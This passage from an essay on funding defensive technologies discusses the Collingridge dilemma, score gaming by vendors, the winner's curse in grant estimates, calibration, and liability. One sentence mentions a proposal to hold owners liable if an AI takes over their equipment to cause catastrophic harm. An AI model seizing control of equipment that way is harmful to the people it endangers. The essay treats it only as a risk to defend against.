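A technology's effects are hardest to foresee early in its development, when they are easiest to change. Before anyone has built a patching system, a funder can still alter its design or cancel it, but can only guess how many organizations will install it. By the time that number is known, thousands of companies may depend on the system, making it hard to change. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. It is a serious problem for Sandbrink and colleagues' approach, which needs foresight and influence at the same time, because each is sometimes possible but that doesn't show that they often occur together.

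The dilemma is a good reason to give early technologies wide ranges and to fund them in stages. The government in the example could spend $1 million on each candidate and decide a year later where to spend the other $7 million. The dilemma is a weaker objection to ranking itself, because a funder who relies on intuition can't predict the future any better.

Vendors can also game a published score. If the government ranks patching products by the share of flaws they fix, a vendor can raise its score by fixing thousands of laptops and leaving the difficult servers alone. Buterin reports a related problem with quadratic funding, which adds money to small donations in a way that favors projects with many donors. Critics complained that it became a popularity contest in which projects had to campaign, while useful software that few people noticed got nothing. Those projects were competing for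 donors, so this is only indirect evidence about scores based on measurements.

Donors in these rounds also had no way to report that a project did harm. When Buterin proposed letting people pay $1 to reduce a project's funding, many people hated the idea. A ranking by defensive benefit has to allow negative scores, and applicants will probably oppose them.

Even if every applicant is honest, the estimated benefit of the top-ranked technology will tend to be too high. Suppose ten candidates would each avert $1.50 of harm per dollar spent, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 50 cents. The highest of the ten estimates will average about $2.27. Funders can correct for this by moving each estimate toward the average result of similar past grants, and moving the most uncertain ones furthest.

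The best reply to these objections is that funders choose anyway, and if they don't write down their estimates, nobody can check them. A funder who predicts that patching will cover 50 percent of losses by the end of 2029 can later find that it covered 30 percent. Over 20 grants, about 18 results should fall within the funder's 90 percent ranges, so if only ten do, the ranges were much too narrow.

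Governments could leave some of the choice between defenses to equipment owners. Buterin suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to compare defenses themselves. Liability might increase sales of patching software, but it wouldn't pay for sequencing a city's wastewater, so somebody would still have to decide how much public money to spend on sequencing.

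Even if a funder can check the estimates, ranking may not lead to better choices than an experienced grant officer's judgment. The funder could test this by randomly dividing similar proposals into two groups, then choosing from one by rank and from the other by judgment. After several years, it could compare the losses averted per dollar, provided the same independent assessors measured both groups.
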